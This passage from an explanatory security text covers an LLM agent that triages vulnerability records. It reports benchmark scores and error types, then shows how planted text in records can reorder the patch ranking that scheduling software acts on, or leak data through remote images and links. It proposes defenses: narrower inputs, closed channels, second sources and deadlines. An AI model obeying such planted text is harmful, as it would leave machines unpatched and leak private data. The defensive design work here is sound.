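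The score for predicting which flaws attackers will exploit is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen exploited flaw above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.821, and the 15 models ranged from 0.519 to 0.856. The score for recommending patches runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong answers. GPT-5 scored 0.702, and the best model scored 0.718.

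A ranking that scores 0.821 can still place many unexploited flaws above an exploited one. As estimated earlier, attackers will soon exploit the flaws in about three of the triage agent's 500 daily records. If the agent ranked flaws as well as GPT-5 did in this test, an average of 0.179 × 497 = 89 unexploited flaws would rank above each exploited one. Even at a score of 0.856, the average would be 72. The agent's inventory searches should help it do better, since they show which flaws matter to this organisation, but its owner can't assume that the dangerous records will be in the top 50.

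Meng and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes into three groups:

- **False connections.** Microsoft's monthly bulletins list many flaws together. When a report mentioned that attackers had used one of them, GPT-5 inferred that they had used the others too.
- **Conflicting sources.** After attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, some advisories said that the patches fully solved the problem, while others warned that intruders' tools could remain on patched servers. The first group gave one system false confidence.
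- **New kinds of attack.** In a case involving MOVEit, a file-transfer product, a model expected an ordinary attack on a single victim and missed the damage to its customers' customers.

An attacker can cause the first two kinds of mistake deliberately, for example by publishing an advisory that contradicts the vendor's.

Better handling of sources reduced some of these errors. When the system preferred recent, corroborated reports and labelled each with its date, errors caused by outdated information fell from 17.53% to 4.25% for general models. A broader remedy changed details that shouldn't matter, such as a report's date, and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. It improved the exploit-prediction scores by only 0.015 to 0.045. Even with every remedy, unfamiliar attacks remained among the most common causes of error, which is a serious weakness in an agent that reads only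 new records.

### When software acts on the ranking

So far, a misleading ranking does harm only if a person acts on it. Suppose the owner wants faster patching and has the scheduling program read the ranking directly and add fixes for the top 50 flaws to that night's patches. The agent still has no write access, but other software saves its ranking to a file that the scheduling program now acts on, so that file belongs in the starting set when the owner works out the blast radius.

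| Round | Component | What it adds to the set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Triage agent, through its saved report | The day's ranking |
| 1 | Scheduling program, which reads the ranking | The patching schedule |
| 2 | Deployment tool, which acts on the schedule | The software on 20,000 machines |
| 3 | None | Nothing, so the process stops |

Apart from the tickets, the set is as large as when the agent had write access. Every acceptance test would still pass, because the agent's own permissions haven't changed. In Biba's terms, a trusted program has begun to read untrusted data.

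The attacker can now leave more machines unpatched in a day than when the agent could close tickets. Each false closure left one machine unpatched, and closures were capped at 80 a day, whereas moving the web server flaw from 10th place to 51st leaves all 140 affected machines unpatched. Because the agent ranks only new records, the flaw won't appear in the next day's ranking, and the machines will stay exposed until somebody notices.

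The attacker could also push flaws up the list. Fifty records with exaggerated descriptions could fill all 50 places. If the scheduling program takes only CVE numbers from the ranking and gets the patches from the organisation's own catalogue, the attacker can waste a night's patching but can't choose what the machines install. If the program also takes a version number or a download link from the report, the attacker might be able to choose what they install.

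The same problem could arise if a coding agent with write access reads the triage report to decide what to fix. If the report quotes a vulnerability record that contains planted text, that text reaches an agent that can act on it.

### Narrower reads and closed channels

The safest way to prevent a leak is to keep the private data away from the model that reads strangers' text. The model could rate each vulnerability record without seeing the inventory, and ordinary software could then combine the rating with the number of affected machines. Planted text could still distort the rating, but the model would have nothing private to leak. However, ordinary software is worse than a model at recognising a product under a slightly different name, so a person would have to match some records.

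If the model needs inventory results, the search tool can return a range instead of an exact count. An exact count between 0 and 20,000 can carry about 14 bits of information. Four ranges, such as "none", "1 to 10", "11 to 100" and "more than 100", carry at most two bits and are usually enough for a ranking.

The owner should then close every outbound channel, including those in the programs that display the report:

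- **Network connections.** The agent's machine can reach only the database, the ticket service and the model's provider, if the model runs elsewhere. A separate program adds the organisation's key to each request to the provider and rejects any other key, which would have stopped the Claude Cowork leak.
- **The report.** Staff read it as plain text, so that no image loads and no link from the agent is clickable. Ordinary software can add a link to each record from its CVE number.
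- **Copies.** If staff forward the report by e-mail or paste it into a chat, that program must also treat it as plain text.

To test whether opening a report loads remote images, the owner can add the address of an image on the organisation's test server to a dummy report. A tester then opens the report in every program that staff use. The test passes if the server receives no request. Even if the test passes, the model's provider still receives whatever the agent reads, so the owner has to trust the provider or run the model in-house.

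### Second sources and limits on automation

Ranking a flaw too low is usually more dangerous than ranking it too high, so the owner can make it harder for the agent to lower a ranking than to raise one. Ordinary software first sets a default ranking from the severity score and the number of affected machines. The agent can move a flaw up freely, but to move one down, it must name a second source that supports the change and that the record's author doesn't control. For logs, Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend making the model cite the fields that support any benign judgement.

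The second source must be independent of the first. If an attacker could falsify each of two unrelated sources 10% of the time, both would be false only 1% of the time. If one source copies the other, both would be false 10% of the time. A record and its copy in the National Vulnerability Database therefore count as one source. An inventory search run directly by ordinary software is better evidence, since the record's author can't change which products the organisation has installed. The default ranking has a similar weakness when the severity score comes from the record's author. Flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities should therefore go to the top whatever their score.

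A person who reviews the ranking needs to see these sources, just as a person who approves staged writes does. Even then, review can fail. In a study of 1,053 paid testers that Willison reports, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that the researchers had slipped into a coding session.

No software should act on the report alone. The scheduling program can still use the ranking if it has its own deadlines, which the ranking can bring forward but never postpone. For example, it might patch every affected machine within 30 days, or within three if the flaw is in CISA's catalogue. If planted text pushes the web server flaw down the ranking, the 140 machines wait at most 30 days, so the attacker gains at most 4,200 machine-days of exposure. That is still considerable, but without the deadline the machines could stay unpatched indefinitely.

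Bringing a patch forward is less risky, though a rushed patch can break machines. The scheduling program can install it on 20 of the 140 machines first and continue the next night only if those 20 still work.
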